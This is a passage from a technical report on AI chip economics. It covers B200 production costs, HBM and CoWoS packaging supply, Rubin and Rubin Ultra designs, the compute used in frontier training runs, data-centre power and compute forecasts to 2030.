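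Larger packages also waste more area at the wafer's round edge. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*, TSMC planned a CoWoS-L interposer of up to 4,719 square mm for 2026, with room for 12 memory stacks. Only nine square interposers of that size would fit on a wafer, covering about 63 percent of the usable area, compared with about 73 percent for the 16 B200 packages.

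### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost down as follows.

| Component | Cost | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14 to $17 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | TSMC's packaging revenue, divided among Blackwell units |
| Packaging losses | about $1,000 ($420 to $1,700) | packaging yield of 65 to 95% |
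| Logic dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer, die yield of 40 to 70% |
| Other parts and assembly | about $500 (the remainder) | power delivery, circuit board, module testing |

Most of the inputs are ranges because NVIDIA and its suppliers publish hardly any of them. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and adds up the cost. The resulting costs have a median of about $6,400.

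A $17,000 wafer with 62 dies and a 60 percent yield works out to about $460 per good logic die, or a little over $900 for two.

Packaging was harder to estimate because TSMC does not publish its CoWoS revenue. Epoch AI started from advanced packaging's share of TSMC's revenue, assumed that 70 to 85 percent of that packaging revenue came from CoWoS, and assigned NVIDIA 63 to 70 percent of CoWoS capacity. It then allowed for NVIDIA paying up to 1.3 times as much per unit of capacity as the average customer, because Blackwell packages are large and complex, and divided the total by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. Epoch AI's bottom-up estimate gives a similar result. In its component model, a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, which is about $1,060 for each of 16 packages, or $1,330 per good package at 80 percent yield.

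The $1,000 for packaging losses is the cost of dies and memory in packages that fail. About $3,800 of parts go into each package, so a yield of 79 percent adds $1,000 to the cost of each good package. The range of $420 to $1,700 corresponds to yields of about 90 to 69 percent. HBM accounts for about 45 percent of the cost of a B200, or about 57 percent including the memory in failed packages.

NVIDIA reportedly sells a B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, so Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's gross margin on the chip at around 80 percent. The margin across all Blackwell sales is probably lower, since most of the revenue comes from servers and racks whose other parts are less profitable. The estimate also leaves out research, software and networking. Even so, NVIDIA can afford to pay more for scarce parts. If the price of HBM doubled, a B200 would cost about $3,700 more to make, roughly a tenth of its selling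 price.

### Blackwell's early packaging yield

Blackwell was the first product to use CoWoS-L in high volume, and its packaging yield was low at the start. Patel, Chu and Nishball described the causes in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (August 2024). Apart from its silicon bridges, a CoWoS-L interposer is mostly organic material, which expands by a different amount from silicon when heated, and this can warp the package. TSMC also has to place the bridges between the two processor dies very accurately, because they carry the 10 TB/s link. Patel and colleagues relayed rumours that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges and the top wiring layers of the processor die.

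NVIDIA later confirmed part of this. When it reported its results that month, it acknowledged changing the "GPU mask to improve production yield" (Fortune, 2024). A mask is the patterned plate that a lithography machine uses to print one layer of a chip. In October, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that a design flaw had made the yield low and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to a Reuters report that Wccftech relayed. In its methodology, Epoch AI assumes that the mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024, but it still models 2025 yields as lower for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

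A failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it as well as the packaging, so making a million B200s at 65 percent packaging yield would take 46 percent more wafers, packaging and memory than at 95 percent.

TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity because it had built mostly CoWoS-S lines in previous years. It was building a new CoWoS-L factory and converting older lines, and Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make output uneven. Huang said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* that NVIDIA would move its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L while continuing to make the H100's generation on CoWoS-S.

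Patel and colleagues reported that the shortage had led NVIDIA to plan a B200A with one processor die, four memory stacks and up to 144 GB of memory, because a package that small could use CoWoS-S. They expected the B200A to replace the B200 in eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA still sold the B200 in those servers, and TechInsights took its B200 from one of them.

### Memory's share of the cost

The B200's cost breakdown is typical of the industry. Epoch AI multiplied the component costs of each AI chip from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon by estimated production, and found that memory's share of the total rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The bracketed ranges in the table show how far each share could move if only that component's cost estimate were wrong.

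| Component | Spending in 2024 ($ billion) | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 52% (48–56) | 63% (60–67) |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 19% (14–24) | 15% (11–19) |
| Logic dies | 3.1 | 7.0 | 14% (12–17) | 13% (10–16) |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 15% (13–18) | 10% (8–10) |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | | |

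The rise in memory's share is fairly certain, because its two ranges do not overlap unless memory's cost is wrong in one direction and every other component's cost is wrong in the other. That combination of errors is unlikely. The fall in packaging's share is less certain.

Memory's share rose because memory capacity per accelerator grew much faster than processor die area. From the H100 to the B300, HBM capacity rose 3.6-fold while die area doubled. By the last quarter of 2025, the B300 made up 63 percent of NVIDIA's unit sales, according to Epoch AI.

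### From packaging to memory

Processor wafers were plentiful when demand for AI chips took off in 2023. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported that TSMC's N5 lines were running at less than 70 percent of capacity because sales of phones and PCs were weak. NVIDIA ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until there was capacity to package them. The supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM limited the production of AI chips, since AI already used most of both.

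Packaging supply was tightest around the turn of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC's capacity grew from an estimated 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to 83–86 percent for the rest of 2025.

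The US designers' share of HBM supply rose instead, from about 64 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 85 percent in the next quarter and 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to growing output of chips with a lot of memory, such as the B300 and Google's TPU v7, and to US export controls on HBM, which took effect in December 2024 and largely closed the Chinese market. Chinese companies had stockpiled beforehand, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. Some of the jump in early 2025 therefore came from Chinese buyers leaving the market.

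| Input | Four designers, 2025 | NVIDIA alone, 2024 | NVIDIA alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | 5% | 7% |

The logic share is small because phones, PCs and many other products use the same nodes. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers together. An AI designer that needed more wafers could outbid other customers for them, but in late 2025 it could not do the same for HBM or CoWoS, which had hardly any other customers.

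These shares are estimates. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from company revenues and inventories, and the wafers per chip from assumed yields. With different assumptions about timing and inventory, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the four designers accounted for over 90 percent of CoWoS and about 12 percent of logic. The annual figures agree well with those of other analysts. TrendForce, for example, put NVIDIA's share of 2025 HBM spending at 68 percent. Quarterly figures are less reliable, and Epoch AI recommends using the annual totals where a quarter looks surprising. The 99 percent figure for CoWoS in early 2025 is one of the least reliable, because in many simulation runs the designers used more capacity than TSMC had.

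### The world's total memory bandwidth

Decode speed depends on memory bandwidth, so the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips is a rough measure of the world's capacity to run models. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated this total at 70 million TB/s for chips shipped since 2022, growing 4.1-fold a year. In theory, that is enough to read the 70 GB model from the previous section a billion times a second, and each read would produce one token for every user in a batch.

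Epoch AI estimated total memory bandwidth by multiplying quarterly shipments of each chip by its bandwidth. The main difficulty was that NVIDIA reports the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has over 40 percent more bandwidth. Epoch AI modelled the switch between them as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six public clues, such as Reuters' report of about 700,000 unsold H200s. Allowing for different versions of each chip gives a range of 68 to 75 million TB/s. The total covers all chips shipped, including any that are not yet installed or have already worn out.

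Bandwidth growth and computing power growth are different measures. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate covers new sales, while the 4.1-fold rate is for a running total that includes the surge of 2023.

### The 2026 shortage and Rubin's production rate

HBM prices jumped in early 2026. In May, Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

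NVIDIA still increased Rubin's output quickly. In August it expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems, which combine Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs, in its third quarter, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). On 1 December, NVIDIA vice-president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, its fastest production increase so far (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

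The Korean article converts this to 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM4 stacks a month, at 72 GPUs per rack and eight stacks per GPU. NVIDIA gave only the number of racks. It sells five kinds of rack under the Vera Rubin name, some without Rubin GPUs, so 72,000 is right only if Buck was counting the NVL72. The stack count also leaves out packaging losses. If Rubin's packaging yield were 80 percent, NVIDIA would need 720,000 stacks a month to ship that many GPUs.

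At that rate, Rubin still used a small part of the world's HBM. The 576,000 stacks hold about 21 million GB, around 8 percent of the monthly supply in late 2025 at Epoch AI's prices. This comparison only indicates scale, because most of that supply was HBM3E and Rubin needs HBM4. Each month's output adds about 1.4 million TB/s of bandwidth, or 2 percent of the 70 million TB/s total.

Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced-node logic wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI chips move to 3 nm and use a larger share of that node's output. At the B200's yields, 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month would need about 4,800 wafers for their compute dies, or 3 percent of the world's monthly 3 nm output in late 2025. NVIDIA would have to make many times as many Rubins before their compute dies alone used a large share of that output, although Google, Amazon and AMD are also moving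 to 3 nm or beyond.

### Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra is the clearest sign that the HBM shortage may be changing designs as well as limiting output. NVIDIA presented it in March 2026 as a much larger package than Rubin, with four compute dies of over 800 square mm each and 16 stacks of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4 (The Decoder, *GTC 2026*, 2026). Its reported speed was 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which is probably a sparse figure because it is twice Rubin's sparse rating. Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* gives its memory as 1 TB and its release date as 2027. NVIDIA also showed a new rack, Kyber, that would hold 144 of these packages.

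The announced design's four dies and 16 memory stacks would cover more than 5,100 square mm even without gaps, which is larger than the biggest CoWoS-L interposer TSMC had planned for 2026. Fitting 1 TB in 16 stacks would require 64 GB per stack, or 16 layers of 4 GB. In August 2026, memory makers were mass-producing 12-layer stacks, and customers were still testing 16-layer stacks of 48 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

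SK hynix's Jaesik Lee explained in that article that adding layers is difficult because a stack can be at most 775 microns tall, the thickness of a processor wafer. The limit exists because the cooling plate has to touch the memory and the processor at the same height. Going from 12 to 16 layers means thinning each memory die to around 50 microns and halving the gaps between them. Lee said the main manufacturing problem is filling such narrow gaps without warping the dies. A newer method that joins the dies' copper pads directly would save height, but SK hynix does not expect it to be ready for HBM4E.

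Reports circulated in July, based on an account by SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA had delayed the Kyber rack from 2027 to 2028. NVIDIA answered, "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that the company did not address the delay. A late Kyber would not necessarily delay the Rubin Ultra GPU, because NVIDIA had also presented it in a 72-GPU rack.

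The reports about memory came after NVIDIA's July statement, which does not cover them. In August The Information reported that NVIDIA was testing versions with 192 or 256 GB, with fewer than 16 stacks and with HBM4 instead of HBM4E, because it was worried about getting enough memory. Tom's Hardware noted that this matched an earlier comment by SemiAnalysis. The Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES also reported the tests, and *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) suggested that cloud companies might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. In September *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks. Unconfirmed reports also say that NVIDIA has dropped the four-die package. NVIDIA has not announced any of these changes.

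Eight 8-layer stacks hold a total of 192 GB with 3 GB layers and 256 GB with 4 GB layers, matching the two capacities in The Information's report. The 12-layer design that DIGITIMES describes as the earlier one could not have reached 1 TB, because even sixteen such stacks with 4 GB layers hold only 768 GB. NVIDIA may therefore have already scaled the design back once before September.

Shorter stacks make sense when memory is scarce, because they have the same bandwidth as taller ones at the same pin speed. An eight-layer stack uses a third fewer memory dies than a 12-layer one, so the same supply can fill 1.5 times as many stacks. A package with eight of these shorter stacks at Rubin's pin speed would still have 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and could generate tokens as fast as Rubin for any model that fits in its memory.

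Less memory per accelerator would hurt users with long contexts. With the 70 GB model from the previous section loaded, a 192 GB accelerator has room for three agent sessions of 200,000 tokens, compared with six on a 288 GB Rubin. If NVIDIA kept four compute dies but only eight HBM4 stacks, each die would also have half as much bandwidth as in Rubin, and more of its arithmetic units would sit idle during decode.

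## What the generations mean for frontier training

A training run for a leading model can occupy more than 100,000 accelerators for months. How many a developer needs depends on the other three factors in this identity:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach, and it falls when they wait for memory or for one another. In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI put utilisation at 20 to 70 percent for AI training, depending on the model's size and how developers divide the model among the chips.

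### A run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer wants to do 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilisation. The cluster then needs a combined peak speed of

10^26 ÷ (7.776 million × 0.35) ≈ 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

or 37 exaFLOP/s, where an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s. The table divides this by each chip's peak. Power covers the accelerators alone.

| Accelerator | Chips needed, BF16 | Power (MW) | Chips needed, FP8 | Power (MW) |
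|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 118,000 | 47 | – | – |
| H100 | 37,000 | 26 | 18,600 | 13 |
| B200 | 16,300 | 16 | 8,200 | 8 |
| GB200, per GPU | 14,700 | 18 | 7,300 | 9 |
| Rubin, highest setting | 9,200 | 21 | 2,100 | 5 |

For the same training work in BF16, the B200 needs a seventh as many chips as the A100 and a third of the power. Rubin needs even fewer chips, but at its highest setting it draws more power than the B200 for the same work. In FP8, Rubin needs far fewer chips and far less power than the B200.

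The FP8 columns are a best case, because developers keep part of the work in 16 bits. If 80 percent of the operations run in FP8 and the rest in BF16, an H100 takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6 of its BF16-only time. Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 0.38 of its own BF16-only time. That is a speed-up of 2.6 times, and Rubin spends more than half its time on the fifth of the work that stays in 16 bits.

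### Real runs from the A100 to Blackwell

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2 × 10^25 operations. The training cluster is commonly reported to have had about 25,000 A100s, which would have needed about 85 days at 35 percent utilisation. OpenAI has not confirmed these figures.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is much better documented. It trained on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 30.8 million GPU-hours, which implies 78 days on that cluster at 35 percent utilisation. This supports using 35 percent in the worked run, although one well-run project may not be representative.

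Colossus, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, was the first of the much larger H100 clusters. According to Epoch AI, it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, still the largest known total as of mid-2026. At 35 percent of peak BF16 throughput, 200,000 H100s would take about 84 days to perform that many operations.

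The first frontier models trained on Blackwell appeared about two years after NVIDIA announced the chip. NVIDIA says OpenAI used both H100-generation GPUs and GB200 racks for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and only GB200 racks for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

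GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was trained in the largest Blackwell run with a published chip count. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

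Jensen Huang caused some confusion by writing of more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips "in NVLink72 racks". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that this could be read as 100,000 racks, or 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI gives its own count in GPUs, which works out to about 1,400 racks.

| Model | Released | Chips | Combined BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Training compute |
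|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 25,000 A100s (reported) | 8 | 2 × 10^25 (est.) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 200,000 H100-equivalents | about 200 | 5 × 10^26 (est.) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | over 100,000 Blackwell GPUs | over 250 | not published |

If Astra's run had used 100,000 GPUs for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, it would have done about 7 × 10^26 operations in BF16 or 1.4 × 10^27 in FP8. OpenAI has not published the run's length or number format.

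Keeping that many chips busy is partly a networking problem. In the usual method of pretraining, all the GPUs work in lockstep, so one late transfer can leave the rest idle. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution, which splits each GPU's 800 gigabit-per-second connection into eight 100-gigabit connections to eight separate networks. A switch that could serve 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second can then serve 512 at 100. With two layers of these switches, and half the ports in the lower layer connected to GPUs, each network can reach 512 × 256 ≈ 131,000 GPUs. Two layers of 64-port switches would reach 2,048.

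The sender spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths at once and stops using a failing path within microseconds. During one recent training run, OpenAI restarted four switches without having to coordinate with the training team. Previously, a broken link between a GPU's network card and its switch would have stopped the job.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's 2024 study, with data up to May of that year, put growth at 4- to 5-fold a year. Grok 4 used 25 times GPT-4's training compute and came 28 months later, which works out to almost exactly 4-fold a year, the bottom of that range.

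Epoch AI has also split the growth among the factors in the identity, using models that ranked in the top 10 by compute when they came out. Because the factors multiply, the share due to faster chips is the logarithm of 1.41 divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 27% |
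| More chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 33% |

The three rates multiply to growth of 3.6 times a year, while training compute measured directly grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to not knowing all three quantities for every model. For the models where it knows all three, their product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have grown, at about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

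Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth. The share depends somewhat on the starting date, because speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year in data from 2017 on, instead of 1.4-fold.

OpenAI's record differs from Epoch AI's average. From the reported GPT-4 cluster to Astra's, the number of chips rose 4-fold and the speed of each chip rose 8-fold, so faster chips account for 60 percent of the increase in peak speed. Part of the reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's average covers many developers and chips, including Google's, while OpenAI went straight from A100s to Blackwell in this comparison. The combined increase is modest for three and a half years. If compute had grown 4-fold a year from GPT-4, a model released in September 2026 would have used about 2.6 × 10^27 operations, about twice what Astra's cluster could do in 90 days of FP8 work. So either Astra's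 run was considerably longer than 90 days, its cluster was well above 100,000 GPUs, or OpenAI fell behind the trend.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, but runs probably can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money.

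The argument is about the cost of starting too early. Suppose a run has to finish on a given date. Starting earlier gives more time, but it commits the developer to older chips and older training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T gets T units of time at an efficiency of exp(−g × T) relative to the finish date, and the product is largest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI's rates are 1.35 times a year for computing per dollar and 3 times for algorithms, so

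T = 12 months ÷ ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 8.6 months,

which is its central estimate. Better chips make the best run shorter, though algorithms matter more in this calculation.

On the current trend, runs will reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, a growth rate of 5 falls to about 3.6 unless developers add chips faster. The calculation assumes that developers cannot upgrade a run partway through, but Epoch AI thinks they can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort.

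### The world's stock of computing power

Industry-wide computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's consumption. The H100 itself had by then fallen below 10 percent of NVIDIA's AI revenue.

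The often-quoted growth rate of 3.3 times a year for global AI computing capacity is out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* fitted it to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022, including 2023, when sales grew about 6-fold. Since 2024 the rate has been 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

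Better chips explain less than half of this growth too, though the share depends on the measure. Computing power per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so total growth of 2.5-fold a year implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. The gain in computing power per dollar therefore accounts for roughly 44 percent of the increase. At the older rates of 3.3-fold for the total and 1.3-fold for computing power per dollar, the share is only 22 percent. OpenAI is near the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about 4-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 1.33 a year for more efficient hardware.

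*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading individual clusters doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. The growth in speed per chip overstates the progress, however, because a B200 also uses more than twice as much wafer, packaging and memory supply as an H100.

### Price and energy

In 2024, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips were becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The newer figure of 49 percent is based on the chips customers actually bought and is adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell came to account for most new spending, so buyers who committed to H100s in early 2024 got almost none of the improvement.

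Chip performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, so the chips for a fixed amount of training cost a third less each year. But the compute used in frontier training grows much faster, at 5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier runs rises 3.5-fold a year, which is about the growth in compute divided by the gain in performance per dollar.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 speed per watt doubled every three years, a gain of 26 percent a year. The supercomputer study found that power needs doubled each year while speed rose about 2.5-fold, so efficiency rose 25 to 30 percent a year. The B200's BF16 speed per watt is 2.9 times the A100's, which is also a gain of about 30 percent a year.

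### What 100 megawatts can do

An operator can replace the chips in a data centre much faster than it can get a bigger grid connection, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Because the available power limits how many chips a site can run, the best chip is the one that does the most useful computing per megawatt. It can be worth replacing an old accelerator that still works, because a newer one would do more computing with the same power.

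NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site assumes the site follows the company's own design and uses an option it calls MaxLPS. The table compares this figure with a simpler rule from Epoch AI, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The last column gives the time for the 10^26-operation run at 35 percent utilisation.

| Accelerator | Site power per GPU (kW) | GPUs in 100 MW | BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | FP8 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Days for 10^26 in BF16 |
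|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.8 | 125,000 | 39 | – | 85 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 71,000 | 71 | 141 | 47 |
| B200 | 2.0 | 50,000 | 113 | 225 | 29 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2.4 | 42,000 | 104 | 208 | 32 |
| Rubin, by the same rule | 4.6 | 22,000 | 87 | 380 | 38 |
| Rubin, NVIDIA's figure | 2.5 | 40,000 | 160 | 700 | 21 |

The two Rubin rows differ by a factor of 1.8, which changes the BF16 comparison with the B200. Rubin is faster than the B200 in both formats on NVIDIA's figure, but on Epoch AI's rule a Rubin site is slower than a B200 site in BF16 and 1.7 times as fast in FP8.

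Rubin's site power per GPU is probably between NVIDIA's figure and twice the chip's power. Doubling the chip's power is likely too pessimistic, because 72 GPUs in a water-cooled rack share networking and cooling efficiently. But NVIDIA's figures leave too little power to run every GPU at its maximum. Forty thousand GPUs fill 556 racks, so each rack gets 180 kW. At 2,300 W each, the GPUs would use 166 kW of that, leaving 14 kW for 36 CPUs, the switches and the site's cooling. At the 1,800 W setting, 50 kW would remain, which is far more plausible. NVIDIA nevertheless calculates the site's 160 exaFLOP/s by assuming that all 40,000 GPUs run at peak speed.

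NVIDIA also projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. Rubin's peak dense throughput is at most 3.5 times the GB200's in any low-precision format, so a 4-fold gain would also require better utilisation, perhaps from the faster links between GPUs. The largest per-GPU training gain over the GB300 in the MLPerf results was 2-fold.

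### When H100-equivalents mislead

H100-equivalents don't account for memory. Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy, but argues that the choice of number format rarely matters because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. Rubin does not follow this pattern.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents (FP8) | Speed relative to H100 in BF16 | Memory per H100-equivalent (GB) | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent (TB/s) |
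|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 84 | 3.5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 127 | 3.5 |
| MI355X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 114 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 4.0 | 33 | 2.2 |

Counting GPUs in H100 equivalents works reasonably well for a developer training mostly in FP8, but it makes a Rubin cluster look more than twice as powerful as it is for one training in BF16. The count is most misleading for running models, where memory usually sets the limit. An H200 counts the same as an H100 although it generates tokens up to 1.4 times as fast, and a Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s although it has only 5.7 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the capacity.

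H100-equivalents can understate or overstate growth in capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed the finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure uses a new index that includes memory and communication between chips. H100-equivalents understated that year's growth because buyers were moving to chips with more memory and larger linked groups. Rubin could make them overstate growth. If NVIDIA ships 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, each month's shipments would add about 640,000 H100-equivalents but only as much memory as 260,000 H100s.

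### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's August 2024 study of whether AI scaling can continue through 2030 examined four possible limits (power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delay in sending signals across a large cluster). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits.

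The power estimate depends on chip trends. The run would be about 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1 405B's, which drew about 27 MW. The study assumed that chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, that using FP8 would double that gain, and that the run would last 3 times as long. Together, these assumptions reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW.

The forecast assumes that efficiency improves by about 26 to 28 percent a year, and hardware since then has matched that rate only in FP8. From the H100 to Rubin at its highest setting, FP8 operations per joule rose 2.7-fold in four years, or 28 percent a year. BF16 operations per joule rose only 1.2-fold, or about 5 percent a year. The forecast counts the move to FP8 separately, so using Rubin's FP8 gain counts part of that move twice if developers were already training in FP8 on H100s. The forecast also depends on developers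 doing nearly all the arithmetic in short formats.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations in nine months would take 1.4 million Rubin GPUs running at 35 percent of FP8 peak, or 19 months of output at 72,000 a month. The GPUs would need 3.5 gigawatts by NVIDIA's count or 6.4 by Epoch AI's rule, so today's hardware could do the run within roughly the power that the study expected for 2030. The run would need 12 million H100-equivalents. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

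The date depends mostly on spending. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4, a run of that size would happen in early 2029. If runs don't get longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year and the run would happen about a year later.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and making more of them a factor of 1.65.

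The total is roughly on course so far. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million at the end of that year were added during it. If new sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will add 25 million in 2026 and about 63 million in 2027, bringing the total to about 100 million. The stock has grown faster than the forecast assumed, but from a somewhat lower start.

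The assumed chip gain is harder to judge because it again depends on the format. Per square mm of compute die, FP8 speed rose only 1.16-fold from the H100 to the B200, far less than two years of 1.35-fold annual growth would give. Rubin then made up the shortfall, reaching about 4.5 times the H100's figure in four years, or 1.46-fold growth a year. In BF16, growth over the same four years was about 1.2-fold a year. The 1.35-fold forecast is therefore a fair average of the two formats, but a developer who could not use FP8 would have seen barely half the forecast annual improvement.
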